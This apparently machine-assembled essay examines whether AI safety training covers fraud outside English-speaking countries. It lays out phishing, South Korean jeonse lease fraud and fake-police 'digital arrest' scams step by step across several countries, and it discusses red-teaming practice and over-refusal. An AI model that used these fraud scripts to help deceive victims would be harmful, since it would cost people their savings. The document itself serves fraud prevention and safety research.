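# Regional Fraud Scripts and the Coverage of AI Safety Training

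## Fraud scripts, safety training and the argument for a gap

In one form of South Korean text-message fraud, the offender buys people's personal details, prepares a malicious phone application and sends out messages with a link to it. Anyone who follows the link installs the application, which takes personal information from the phone, and the offender uses that information to charge payments to the victim. Leclerc and Morgenthaler (2023) give this outline in *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts*. Two other researchers pieced it together from stories victims posted online.

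Frauds of this general kind turn up in many countries, but the details are often specific to one country, such as a payment system, a government office, a way of renting a home, or a belief about luck or illness. Offenders can ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write fraudulent messages, and recipients can ask them whether a message is genuine. Developers use safety training partly to make their models refuse the offenders and warn the recipients. The question is whether models whose safety training centres on English and on Western fraud protect people in other countries less well.

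### Crime scripts

A fraud script is the ordered steps of a fraud, from first contact to payment, with the roles and lines for each step. The idea comes from crime script analysis, a method in criminology. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Derek Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science, where Schank and Abelson had suggested that people store their knowledge of everyday routines in something like a theatre script. Their favourite example was a restaurant visit: enter, wait for a seat, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave. Cornish argued that crimes have the same form, with scenes in a rough order, a cast, props and locations.

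Cornish intended crime scripts to help people prevent a crime by finding the step that is easiest to disrupt. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing matches preventive measures to the steps of his car-theft script, with alarms and immobilisers next to the step where the thief starts the car and vehicle tracking next to the aftermath.

Scripts also come at different levels of generality. In Cornish's example, theft of property includes robbery, which includes robbery from the person, which in turn includes the subway mugging, a script specific enough for him to call it a "track". *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) applies the same levels to fraud, moving from fraud in general to dating fraud, then the online romance scam, and finally tracks that show how the scam changes with the platform or the type of victim. It also draws on 50 empirical studies to build a romance-scam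 script of nine scenes. The script runs from preparation and the choice of a target, through first contact, a move to private messages and a long period of grooming, to the sting, the payment, further extortion and an aftermath in which the victim may lose money again. The script allows for variation, since offenders have several ways of getting through each scene and return to earlier scenes when a victim hesitates.

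Phishing, or fraud by messages that imitate a trusted sender, is a simpler example of a script and its parts. The left and middle columns below follow Leclerc and Morgenthaler's summary of two phishing studies. The right-hand column lists what someone adapting the script for another country would have to check.

| Step | What the offender does | What may differ by country |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Forms a group, obtains fake websites and bulk-messaging software, recruits money mules (people whose accounts the stolen money passes through) | Which bank to imitate, how easily people open accounts |
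| First contact | Sends an email or text that appears to come from the victim's bank | The channel that customers expect their bank to use |
| Theft of details | Leads the victim to a fake website that collects personal information | What a customer needs in order to log in |
| Phone call | Poses as a bank employee and says that a new security measure requires the victim to share a code | Whether banks use such codes, whether their staff really phone customers |
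| Transfer | Moves the money to a mule's account | The payment system, its speed and its limits |
| Cashing out | Withdraws cash, or buys goods such as cars and resells them | Cash machine limits, which goods resell easily |

The script structure is the set of steps and pressures that stay the same when the names, institutions and language change. Here it consists of a trusted sender, a plausible reason for urgency and a secret that the victim hands over. The right-hand column lists the local detail, which is the institution, payment method, platform, belief or wording that ties a script to one place.

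Criminologists differ on how much local detail matters. Leclerc and Morgenthaler reviewed 19 script studies, covering frauds as different as romance scams and stolen-card markets, and found three shared elements, which suggests a common structure: communicating with the victim, recruiting enablers and using money mules. However, they searched only English-language records, so the sample leans towards frauds already described in English. Cornish warned against "premature abstraction and generalization". He wanted analysts to start from a specific instance of a specific crime and work upwards, because grouping crimes by one or two shared features risks hiding the differences that determine whether a countermeasure works. An AI developer who puts "scams" on a list of forbidden topics starts from the general category instead.

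The evidence behind a script also limits what the script can contain. Victims can describe a fraud from first contact onwards but know little about the preparation, which police files and offenders can fill in. *Voice phishing fraud and its modus operandi*, an early script study of Korean telephone fraud, used 182 case files and 229 posts from internet portals. *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways* (Lazarus, Abubakari and Oseh-Ovarah, 2026) used court files and interviews with active and former romance fraudsters. Where nobody has done such work, the local script may be known only to the offenders and their victims.

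### How a model acquires safety behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge, including a good deal about crime, but does not teach it to withhold that knowledge. Developers add safeguards later. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one developer's approach, which consists of a policy, training, tests before release, and detection and monitoring afterwards. Any of these stages can miss a particular country's frauds.

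Developers begin by listing what the model should not do. Anthropic has a usage policy and asks outside specialists to look for weak spots in it. The specialists it mentions work on terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health. It mentions none who work on fraud, although it may well not have named them all, and it does want Claude to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. Smaller research projects use much shorter lists of harms. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) has five categories of request to refuse, one of which covers phishing, scams and misinformation together. That category formally includes every kind of fraud, but the kinds it covers in practice depend on who writes the examples.

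**Example requests.** Each category then needs example requests that a model should refuse. In the five-category project, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini some examples and had them generate more, for a total of 100 requests per category. Fraud shares a category with misinformation, so at most 100 requests represent all fraud. A model asked for typical scam requests will probably return the scams that its training text mentions most, unless the prompt names others.

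Many projects reuse public collections instead of writing their own prompts. For example, *TAP* (2026) takes its unsafe prompts from three widely used sets, HarmBench, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so its prompts miss whatever those sets leave out. Better local data may exist but be unavailable. For *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026) assembled a corpus of 185,300 scam cases with material from the Korean National Police. They do not publish the real scam conversations because fraudsters could use them to write new scenarios or exploit the victims' information. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents developers in other countries from training on some of the best records of Korean fraud.

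**Training to refuse.** In fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the responses they want and adjust its parameters until such responses become likely. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a simple version in which researchers pair each harmful prompt with one of 20 stock sentences, such as "I can't assist with that", and mix in two harmless prompts for every harmful one. Here, refusal means that a model declines to help someone plan, write or run a fraud.

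Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the responses used in safety training into the stock refusal and the explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on stock refusals made models rely on superficial cues, so that they confused a question about where to shoot a good photo with a question about shooting someone. Training on the explanations alone reduced these mistakes at a comparable level of safety. The paper dealt with harmless requests that sound harmful, but the same reliance on cues would plausibly also cause mistakes with local fraud, where harmful requests sound harmless. A request for a courteous text message from a bank, for example, contains no alarming word in any language.

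Some developers no longer train models simply to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that such training is brittle when the user's intent is unclear. Their example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from a pupil or from someone building a bomb. The newer method trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits on what the answer contains. In fraud cases, the model must still judge whether a particular bank message or contract would do harm, and for that it may need to know how the bank or the contract normally works.

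Red-teaming means testing a model with inputs designed to draw out unsafe behaviour. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers unsafely, so lower is safer. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming data. Twenty treated red-teaming as a search through the vast number of possible prompts for those that make the model fail, and 19 worked on single-turn tests, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer. A fraud script runs over many exchanges, so a single-turn test can contain one line of it or a request for the whole script, but not the slow build-up in which each step looks reasonable after the one before.

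An average score can also make a regional gap hard to see. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document released with the model, Anthropic reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chat product, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of the harmful single-turn requests. If frauds peculiar to one country made up one in every 200 of those requests, a model that failed on all of them would lose half a percentage point, and readers could not tell from the total which requests had lowered the score.

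Developers watch for misuse after a model is released. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate models that look for specific kinds of violation in real time. It also groups conversations by topic, studies serious cases and compares them with outside reports. Problems found this way inform later training. Anthropic says that before the 2024 election in the United States, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that Claude might give outdated information, and added a banner that sent American users to an authoritative source. That fix required knowledge of the local institution, testing for the local failure and the company's attention. All three may be missing when a fraud targets renters or pensioners in a smaller market.

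### Refusal and recognition

Most of the methods described above concern refusal. Recognising a fraud aimed at the user or at the model itself is a different behaviour. The phone call in the phishing script can illustrate both.

Refusal applies when an offender asks a model to write a script in which a bank employee tells a customer that a new security measure requires her to read out a code. The safe response is to decline, or at least to leave out anything usable. Recognition applies when the customer asks the model whether to give the code that has just arrived on her phone to a caller who says he is from her bank. The safe response is to tell her that this looks like fraud and that she should hang up and ring the bank herself.

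A model can pass either test and fail the other. If the offender claims to be preparing staff training for a bank, the model may write the call, even though it would have warned the customer about the same words. A model that refuses anything mentioning a scam may still reassure the customer, because she has asked for nothing harmful and refusal training did not cover her case. Refusing and warning also apply to different parts of the script. Offenders want help with preparation as well as with the lines, while the customer sees only what happens after first contact, often one message at a time.

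Researchers therefore measure fraud recognition as a separate task. In one of the nine tasks that Kim and colleagues define, a model labels a conversation as fraudulent or benign. Without benign conversations, a model could score perfectly by labeling everything as fraud. A false alarm is a legitimate message or practice that a model labels as fraud, and people who get many false alarms stop listening. The corresponding mistake in responding to requests is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. Anthropic tests for it with a separate set of benign prompts.

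Recognizing fraud also matters when a model acts on someone's behalf. A model that pays bills can receive a fake invoice, and there may be no person checking it.

### Language, country and culture

Tests outside English usually vary the language. The prompt that generates test requests in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) has slots for a category, a specific crime, a style and a language, but none for a country. Anthropic's seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Such tests can show whether a model refuses as reliably in Hindi as in English. They do not by themselves show whether it refuses to help with Indian fraud, because a request about a fake American tax refund still describes an American fraud when it is translated into Hindi.

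The same language can also be used for fraud in several countries. People run frauds in English against bank customers in Nigeria, India and Singapore, and a test confined to English could cover the frauds in all three countries or in none. French is spoken in both Paris and Dakar, but the two cities have different payment systems and different offices that a fraudster would impersonate.

Culture is harder to define than either. It includes how people respond to an official's orders, what they owe relatives, and whom they ask about an illness or a run of bad luck. These habits cross borders, and within one country they vary between young and old or between city and countryside. A fraud that relies on fear of the police and one that sells a ritual cure may target the same people but require quite different warnings.

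Localisation means adapting a test item to another country's institutions and habits, not only translating its words. A tester can measure what this adds by taking one American and one Korean fraud with the same script structure and writing each in both English and Korean. If a model does worse on both frauds in Korean, the problem is the language. If it does worse on the Korean fraud in both languages, the problem is the local detail. If it does worse only on the Korean fraud in Korean, the problem is the combination, which a test of translated American items would have missed. The comparison depends on how well the two frauds are matched, because a Korean item that is subtler than its American partner will produce a difference caused by the subtlety rather than the language or local detail.

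### The argument for a gap

The case for thinking that some people get less protection has three premises:

1. Fraud differs between countries in ways that matter for detection.
2. Safety data and safety tests omit many of these forms.
3. Safety behaviour that a model learned on the included forms does not carry over to the omitted ones.

Therefore models protect people in some countries less well. None of the premises is strange, and none is obviously true either.

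It is easy to believe that fraud differs between countries, but whether it differs "in ways that matter for detection" is disputed. If the Korean version of a scam differed from the British one only in the name of the bank, anyone who knew one would spot the other. The three elements that Leclerc and Morgenthaler found across frauds are some reason to expect this. A fraud whose warning signs depend on local knowledge would support the premise, as would an ordinary practice that looks like fraud to an outsider. Under the Korean lease called jeonse, for example, a tenant hands over a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, so a large deposit is little evidence of fraud to a Korean adviser. Evidence against the premise would be people or models identifying unfamiliar foreign frauds about as well as domestic ones from the structure alone.

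The claim about omission can be tested by measuring the coverage gap, which is the difference between the frauds people meet and the frauds included in a model's safety data and tests. This requires a record of the frauds people in a country meet, such as police statistics or reports to a national hotline, and an inventory of the data to compare with it. Counting the missing types alone would be misleading, because omitting twenty rare frauds may matter less than omitting the one that takes most of the money. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues discuss one of the reasons to expect omissions, the argument that the people who decide what to test build in their own threat models. But companies keep most of their training data private, so even if an inventory shows that public datasets are narrow, a developer may have better material of its own.

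The argument then depends on whether safety behaviour carries over to regional scripts that safety training did not cover, which is much less clear. Before safety training, models are trained on newspapers, court reports and police warnings from many countries. A model that has learned why deceiving someone out of their savings is wrong, and how a Korean lease works, could recognise a lease fraud without having seen a safety example about Korea, whereas a model that has instead learned to react to certain words could not. *TAP* cautions that a model trained on one distribution of unsafe prompts may refuse too rarely when the style of attack is new, but it presents this as a caveat about deployment and does not test it on fraud.

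Matched items like those described above would provide better evidence. A drop in refusal or recognition when only the local detail changes would support the premise, while level rates would weaken it. Researchers can also ask the model directly what the local fraud is. If it describes the fraud accurately but still helps to commit it, it has the knowledge and fails to apply it. If it cannot describe the fraud, the problem is simpler: it lacks the knowledge, and more safety training of the usual kind would probably not fix that. Developers could also add local examples to one copy of a model and the same number of extra Western examples to another. If only the first copy improves on local fraud, the lack of local examples very likely caused the gap.

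A poor score can also exaggerate the harm. A model that writes a language badly may agree to produce a fraudulent message that no native speaker would believe. A test that counts agreement records an unsafe answer, even though the offender has gained little. Conversely, a model may decline in correct Korean for a reason unrelated to the fraud, and the test records a success.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only the protection the model provides. Banks that delay suspicious transfers may make up for a model that misses a local scam. Where few people consult a chatbot, its failure to recognise fraud does them little harm, though offenders elsewhere can still use it against them. The argument may also apply differently to refusal and recognition. A model might be quite good at refusing to help with unfamiliar frauds, because the person asking has to explain what he wants.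 It might still fail to recognise those frauds when a potential victim consults it, because she does not know what she is looking at.

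## The fake-police call in five countries: what is local and what travels

In a "digital arrest", callers pose as police, accuse someone of an offence and keep them on a video call until they have transferred their savings. *Digital Arrests Are Not Uniquely Indian* (Manur, 2026) points to the same fraud in Japan, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. The paper describes a 2026 meeting of senior Indian police officers and rejects their conclusion that the crime is peculiarly Indian. The officers thought it worked because Indians fear the police more than other people do.

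The officers' view supports the premise that fraud differs between countries in ways that matter for detection, while Manur's view counts against it.

### A digital arrest, step by step

Infinity Compliance's *Inside India's scariest scam* describes a case that began one August morning with a call to Biren Yadav, a 77-year-old former air force officer who was alone at home in Gurugram, near Delhi. A woman who claimed to represent the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India read out his correct address, tax number and Aadhaar number (the identity number India issues to residents). She said that one of his phones was transmitting "anti-national messages" and that the regulator would freeze all his numbers unless the cyber police cleared his name. Without asking for money, she had given him a reason to want to talk to the police.

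The accusation comes next, if the caller has not already made it. In Manur's account, the caller claims to be from the Central Bureau of Investigation, customs or a police cyber cell, and says that a money-laundering case involves the victim's Aadhaar number, or that officers have found drugs. The number makes the story believable because a caller who knows it seems to have access to official records, and because Indians use Aadhaar for so many things that a victim can easily imagine a criminal using it too. Offenders don't need such access, though. net.wars' *How the other half scams* cites the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which reports that sellers have offered almost every Indian's data online after repeated breaches.

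The offenders then move the victim to a video call, where someone poses as a police officer. In an elaborate 2024 case, offenders targeted S.P. Oswal, a businessman in his eighties, using WhatsApp, Skype and a deepfake of a well-known judge.

On the video call, the callers tell the victim that she is under arrest and must stay on camera, sometimes for days. Indian law has no such arrest, the lawyer Jayesh Bhandekar told IndiaSpend for *How India's Cyber Crime Incidence Is Rising*, but staying on camera keeps her from talking to anyone who might know that. BasisPoint Insight's *The Anatomy of a Digital Arrest Scam* notes that people who live alone are easier to isolate. net.wars describes another case in which the victim managed to fetch his mother, who told the callers to come and arrest them if the matter was so serious. Nothing happened, and she saved him about $10,000.

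Finally, the victim moves the money, often in instalments. One victim told DW that having sent it herself bothered her most. The fraud is hard for a bank to stop because the real customer is making the payment with her own password.

### The same call with other badges

Many of the Japanese calls come from abroad, from numbers that begin with +1, according to Adnkronos' *Fake Police Scams in Tokyo Down Nearly 40 Pct in Jan.-May*. The callers then steer the victim to social media. The "officers" say they must check all of the victim's money as part of an investigation, and that the victim can avoid arrest by transferring it online (The Japan Times, 2025).

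In Singapore, the first caller usually poses as a bank or insurance employee and mentions a suspicious card transaction or policy. When the victim says she knows nothing about it, the caller transfers her to a fake official, who accuses her of money laundering. This version accounts for 91.7 percent of the official-impersonation cases in the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. In Taiwan, scammers warn victims that their bank account is "under investigation", then show them forged documents and AI-generated police backdrops and uniforms on a video call, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

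The table sets these versions side by side. The left-hand column is the script structure. Everything to its right is local detail.

| Script structure | India | Japan | Singapore | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reports an official-sounding problem | Telecom regulator or customs | Police, often on an international call | Bank, insurer, airline or phone company | Bank or household registration office | Federal official, by call, text or AI voice message |
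| The problem becomes an accusation, tied to something the victim really has | Aadhaar number | Bank account or mobile contract | Credit card or insurance policy | Bank account | Social Security number |
| An "officer" appears, with proof | Central Bureau of Investigation or cyber police, on video | Police with a badge and arrest warrant, on video | Singapore police, immigration or financial regulator, or China's police | Police and prosecutors, on video or the messaging app LINE | Drug Enforcement Administration |
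| The victim stays in contact, away from advice | "Digital arrest" for hours or days | Move from the phone to social media | Direct handover from "bank" to "official" | Demands for secrecy | Video "detention" in some immigrant communities |
| The victim hands over money for a check or for safekeeping | Bank transfers in instalments | Online transfer of all assets, gold, cryptocurrency | "Safety accounts", cash, gold, cryptocurrency | Bank cards, gold, transfers for "monitoring" | Money, or access to accounts |

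The American column fits least well. Manur writes that the American version swaps in the Drug Enforcement Administration and a Social Security number and is otherwise identical. But the FBI's category of government impersonation is wider. MeriTalk (2026) reports that it includes texts and voice messages, supposedly from a senior official, meant to gain access to someone's personal accounts, which is closer to phishing. Frank on Fraud's *Digital Arrest Scams Explained* (2026) finds that the long video detention occurs in the United States mainly among immigrant diaspora communities, and that American agencies do not use the term "digital arrest".

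The steps match closely in the other four countries. In a case from the Taiwan FactCheck Center, a caller posing as a household registration clerk passed a 53-year-old civil servant on to a fake policeman, who told him that he was a suspect and that the authorities had to take custody of his property. Over three meetings, the civil servant handed over gold and other assets worth more than NT$16 million (about $530,000). Only the registration office and the gold would be unfamiliar to an Indian reader.

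However, the local details in the script do not always match the country where the victim lives. In 8.3 percent of the Singapore cases, the final caller claims to be a Chinese official and asks for "bail" or investigation money. The police in Hong Kong, which is outside Manur's comparison, reported about 2,500 student victims in one year, with losses above HK$300 million. According to HKCSS's *詐騙案 6 年來首見跌幅*, a Hong Kong social-service publication, offenders chose overseas and mainland students because they did not know how Hong Kong's institutions work, and told them to keep the matter from their parents. So a model cannot choose the right local details from the user's location alone, since a Chinese student in Singapore may need to know what the police in China do and do not do by phone.

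### How much people lose

Manur gives 17,264 cases and losses of ₹644 crore (6.44 billion rupees) for India in 2025, and attributes these figures to the government's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. They cannot be on the same basis as those India's Ministry of Home Affairs gave parliament in March 2025, in *Combating Digital Arrest, Blackmail, and Cyber Impersonation of Law Enforcement Agencies*. According to Inc42's *Indians Lost INR 1,935 Cr To Digital Arrest Scams In 2024* (2025), the ministry counted 17,718 incidents in January and February alone, more than Manur gives for the whole year.

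The ministry's count includes related cybercrimes as well as digital arrest, so Manur's may simply be narrower. The average loss is about ₹373,000 per case in Manur's figures and ₹119,000 in the ministry's, as one would expect if the wider count includes many smaller frauds. But BasisPoint Insight reports a third count, from the National Crime Records Bureau, of about 4,439 cases by August 2025, so the figure of 17,264 is best treated as provisional.

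Manur's figure for Japan, ¥98.5 billion, is better supported. It comes from the National Police Agency, and Adnkronos also reports it. *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar* gives later agency figures that are slightly higher, at 11,014 cases and ¥100.5 billion. Either total is about 70 percent of what Japan lost to "special fraud", a police category that consists mostly of telephone fraud.

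The primary source for the United States is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Taiwan's figures come from its Criminal Investigation Bureau and cover seven months.

| Country and period | Cases | Losses | Loss per head | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 (Manur) | 17,264 | ₹644 crore | $0.05 | $4,300 |
| India, 2024 (ministry, wider category) | 123,672 | ₹1,935.5 crore | $0.15 | $1,800 |
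| Japan, 2025 | 11,014 | ¥100.5 billion | $5.40 | $61,000 |
| Singapore, 2025 | 3,363 | S$242.9 million | $30 | $55,000 |
| Taiwan, January–July 2025 | 3,114 | NT$6.2 billion | $8.80 | $66,000 |
| United States, 2025 (wider category) | 32,424 | $797.9 million | $2.30 | $25,000 |

The dollar figures assume about ₹87, ¥150, S$1.31 and NT$30 to the dollar, and mid-2020s populations.

By these figures, Japan lost roughly a hundred times as much per head as India, or about 35 times as much using the ministry's wider count for 2024. Japanese income per head is around twelve times India's, and adjusting for that cuts the ratios to about nine and three. Indian victims also very probably report less often. Manur guesses that after such adjustments the two countries might end up roughly level, which is possible, but nobody knows how large the reporting adjustment should be. India would be the outlier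 the police officers had in mind only if the figures were enormously wrong. Singapore's losses per head are far above those of the other countries.

Even in India, the fraud accounts for only a small part of the money lost to cybercrime. Manur's figure of ₹644 crore is about 3 percent of the ₹22,495 crore that ThePrint reports for all Indian cybercrime in 2025. In Singapore, official impersonation accounted for 26.6 percent of scam losses.

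### Fear, trust, supply and payments

The reason the fraud works matters for detection, because each explanation leads to a different prediction about where the script will appear next and which parts of it will change.

The Indian officers' explanation was fear, and victims' accounts give it some support. The woman who spoke to DW said that the callers "use your fear against you". The Lowy Institute's *India's digital arrest scams* offers a broader explanation, that offenders exploit both cultural predispositions and cognitive biases. Of these, only the cultural predispositions would set India apart. People everywhere tend to obey an authority who is in a hurry, and GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) explains the American cases in much the same way, by the authority and urgency that people associate with institutions.

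Manur gives two arguments against the idea that victims obey out of fear. The countries with the worst police-impersonation problems, he says, are the ones where people have the most confidence in the police, which is the opposite of what the fear explanation predicts. He also thinks fear doesn't fit how victims behave. They stay on the line for hours, call no lawyer and move money in instalments. People who distrust the police, he argues, would hang up, demand proof or ask what it costs to make the problem disappear. In his view, victims obey because they believe the police are real, competent and legitimate.

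The first argument greatly weakens the claim that the crime is uniquely Indian, but it weakens the claim that fear plays a part less, because a national average doesn't show how the people who paid felt about the police.

The second argument separates trust and fear too sharply. Someone who believes that competent police are about to arrest her has reason both to obey and to be terrified. Japanese callers appeal to both trust and fear, presenting the transfer as cooperation with an investigation and as a way to stay out of jail. According to the FactCheck Center, Taiwanese police say that victims comply because they trust officials or fear authority. The script probably depends on victims believing that the caller has the power to punish them, and both trust and fear can accompany that belief.

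Culture may still shape what the callers say. The accusation of sending "anti-national messages" was presumably chosen for an Indian listener, while a Japanese caller talks about mobile contracts. This is a smaller role than the officers gave culture, but it matters to anyone writing test items.

Manur favours supply as the explanation. Indian government data suggest that nearly half the operations run out of Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. A Japanese broadcaster filmed inside a compound near the Thai-Cambodian border and found rooms built to look like police stations of several countries, with trafficked workers using different scripts for different markets. Taiwanese syndicates were already running the script a decade before India's wave, and Philippine police were raiding their call centres in 2014.

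Police elsewhere also report scam calls made from abroad. The Japan Times reports that Aichi police arrested 29 Japanese nationals in August 2025 on suspicion of phone scams run from Cambodia. The Tokyo Reporter's *Cambodia-based scammers posing as police arrested over ¥240 million crypto fraud* (2026) describes two more arrests. According to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026), the FBI says many of the American calls start in overseas call centres.

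The timing also suggests that the increase came more from what criminal groups did than from local conditions. Between 2024 and 2025, cases more than doubled in Japan, rose by 123.6 percent in Singapore and rose by 87 percent in the United States. Payment systems, identity numbers and trust in the police do not change that much in a year, while criminal groups can hire, move and copy a profitable script. Part of the rise may come from better counting, but for that to explain the increase in all three countries, three police forces would have had to improve their counting at the same time.

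Supply explains why the calls resemble each other better than it explains why they succeed. A group also needs people who speak the victim's language, which is presumably why Japanese nationals were working in Cambodia. AI may reduce that need. News On Japan's *AI Deepfakes Behind Fake Police Scams* reports that Osaka police suspect offenders used AI to generate or alter the face of an "officer" on a recorded video call. If voices and fluent dialogue become as easy to generate, a group could try a new country without recruiting there first.

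Offenders also respond to local countermeasures. In Tokyo, fake-police cases fell from 1,083 in the first half of 2025 to 709 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, all special fraud, under a definition that now includes investment and romance fraud, rose from 2,694 cases to 3,138. These provisional figures are from the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026). A senior officer credited the earlier part of the fall to anti-fraud measures and mentioned a crime-prevention app whose downloads had doubled. Offenders may also have switched to other scripts, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

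Manur has a hypothesis about payments that he calls "very undercooked". Japan, Singapore, Taiwan, China and India all have instant transfers that are hard to reverse, whereas countries that rely on cards and chargebacks seem to do better. Yet many victims do not pay by instant transfer. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026) reports at least 131 cases in Singapore in 2025 in which victims bought gold bars and handed them over. The Tokyo Reporter's *Fake cops swindle ¥5.8 billion in gold bullion* (2026) describes fake officers in Japan who had victims buy bullion for an "asset investigation". In Hyogo, a prefecture in western Japan, internet banking accounted for 47.9 percent of fake-police losses, according to the Hyogo Prefectural Police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について*, so about half of the money was paid in other ways.

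Bank transfers are not always final. Singapore's Anti-Scam Command froze and recovered about S$117.7 million in ordinary currency across all scams in 2025. Gold is heavy and slow to move, but the police have trouble tracing it. Offenders appear to want money that nobody can get back, and instant transfer is one of several ways to get it.

Finally, Manur suggests that a universal digital identity makes the accusation plausible, because an Indian's Aadhaar number connects to almost everything she does. This explains the Indian wording well but the fraud as a whole less well, since the Japanese and Singaporean versions usually start from a bank account, a phone contract or a credit card, and the American one needs only a Social Security number. Scammers could probably use any record that most people have and few monitor.

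The comparison cannot show how much each cause contributes. Manur chose these countries because fake-police fraud is a problem there, and he offers his ideas as hypotheses. Most of the countries combine trusted police, fast payments and national identity numbers, so one of these could look like the cause when it is really another. Countries with other combinations of traits would help separate the causes. Brazil has instant payments and a near-universal taxpayer number, but much lower confidence in the police than Singapore. Sweden has all three traits, but few scam workers speak its language. If fake-police fraud turned out to be common in Brazil and rare in Sweden, trust in the police would look much less important, and the supply of callers who speak the local language much more important.

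### What a model needs to know

For detection, it matters little which explanation of why people obey is right. The calls have a common structure, and a model that learned it from the Japanese version should be able to apply it to the Indian one. The most telling sign is the demand at the end that the victim move her savings to the police for inspection or safekeeping, since police in none of these countries clear a suspect that way. A model should learn this as a rule about assets in general, because the means of payment changes quickly and a model that associates the fraud with bank transfers would miss a demand for gold. In 2025 the Singapore police observed victims sending money to accounts with payment providers such as YouTrip and opening new cryptocurrency accounts, after earlier cases that involved cash, gold, jewellery and watches.

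A rule about the last step is of limited use to someone who asks for advice after the first. Suppose Yadav had hung up and asked a chatbot whether the telecom regulator really cuts people off for sending illegal messages. He would have had no demand for money or video call to report, so whether the model warned him would depend on the information it had about the regulator. The Singapore version is even harder to recognize at this stage, because real banks do phone customers about suspicious card transactions. The earlier a victim asks, the more the answer depends on local detail, and an early warning is much more useful than one that arrives after the transfers.

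The most useful local facts are what the authorities never do and whom to call instead. Japanese police never contact people by LINE, video call or international call, according to the Hyogo Prefectural Police (2025). Taiwanese investigators take statements in person and do not question anyone over LINE, and the number to check with is 165. Singapore officials never ask people over the phone to transfer money, give banking log-in details or install an app from an unofficial store, and they never transfer a call to the police. The helpline is 1799. In India, the most important fact is that "digital arrest" does not exist, and the helpline is 1930. For an American, the model has to recognise the fraud without the phrase "digital arrest".

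Such rules also help to prevent false alarms, if the model applies each one to the right country. A model that had learned to distrust every call from an official would tell people to ignore real investigators. One that applied Japan's ban on video calls everywhere would be wrong wherever the police do interview people by video. Rules can also go out of date. Singapore's banks are introducing in-app notifications that confirm a genuine call from the bank, so advice that was complete in 2025 may soon leave out the quickest way for a customer there to check.

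## Frauds that depend on local institutions, payment systems and beliefs

Fake-police calls spread easily between countries because nearly all countries have police, telephones and bank accounts. Other frauds, such as South Korean lease fraud, imitate a practice that exists in only a few countries, and someone who doesn't know the practice will struggle to tell the fraudulent version from the ordinary one. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for ten countries, gives lease fraud as an example of a harm that nobody would discover by translating English prompts.

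### How a Korean tenant loses her deposit

A jeonse tenant pays the landlord a deposit instead of rent, typically 40 to 80 percent of the property's value (Tariq, 2026, *Priced In or Bet On?*). The tenant gets it back when they leave, usually after two years. The landlord need not place the deposit in escrow with a third party, so the tenant bears the risk that the landlord cannot repay it.

This made sense for decades, though it sounds reckless to an outsider. Park (2026) explains in *Jeonse* that the system spread in the 1970s, when Korean banks lent mainly to industry and few households could get a mortgage. The landlord received, in effect, an interest-free loan, while the tenant paid no rent and kept her savings together for a home of her own. The system worked well while interest rates were high and house prices rose. Monthly rent has since become more common and accounted for 62.2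 percent of housing leases in the first eight months of 2025.

The fraud uses the same contract, but the landlord has already borrowed heavily against the flat and hides the loan or plays it down. He takes the deposit and spends it, often on another flat. When he stops paying the bank, a court auctions the flat and divides the proceeds among the creditors in order of rank. Under the Housing Lease Protection Act, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, a tenant who has moved in, registered her address and had an official date put on the contract ranks ahead of later creditors, but still behind a bank with an earlier mortgage.

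Suppose the flat is worth ₩200 million and the tenant pays a deposit of ₩120 million (roughly $85,000), or 60 percent of the value, which is quite normal. The landlord already owes a bank ₩140 million on the flat, and the flat sells for ₩160 million at auction. Ignoring interest and costs, the money is divided as follows.

| | No earlier mortgage | Earlier mortgage | Earlier mortgage, with small-deposit protection |
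|---|---|---|---|
| Bank receives | nothing | ₩140 million | ₩105 million |
| Tenant receives | ₩120 million | ₩20 million | ₩55 million |
| Tenant loses | nothing | ₩100 million | ₩65 million |

The last column reflects a special rule under which a tenant with a small deposit gets a limited sum even before the bank does. Under the limits set in 2023, the rule applied in Seoul to deposits of up to ₩165 million and protected up to ₩55 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jeonse Fraud Priority Repayment*.

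However, the date of the mortgage determines which year's limits apply. One Incheon tenant paid ₩72 million in 2019 and ₩90 million when he renewed in 2021. His ceiling was ₩80 million, the 2017 figure, so he lost the protection when he renewed. An adviser who looked up only the 2023 ceiling for Incheon, ₩145 million, would have told him he was covered.

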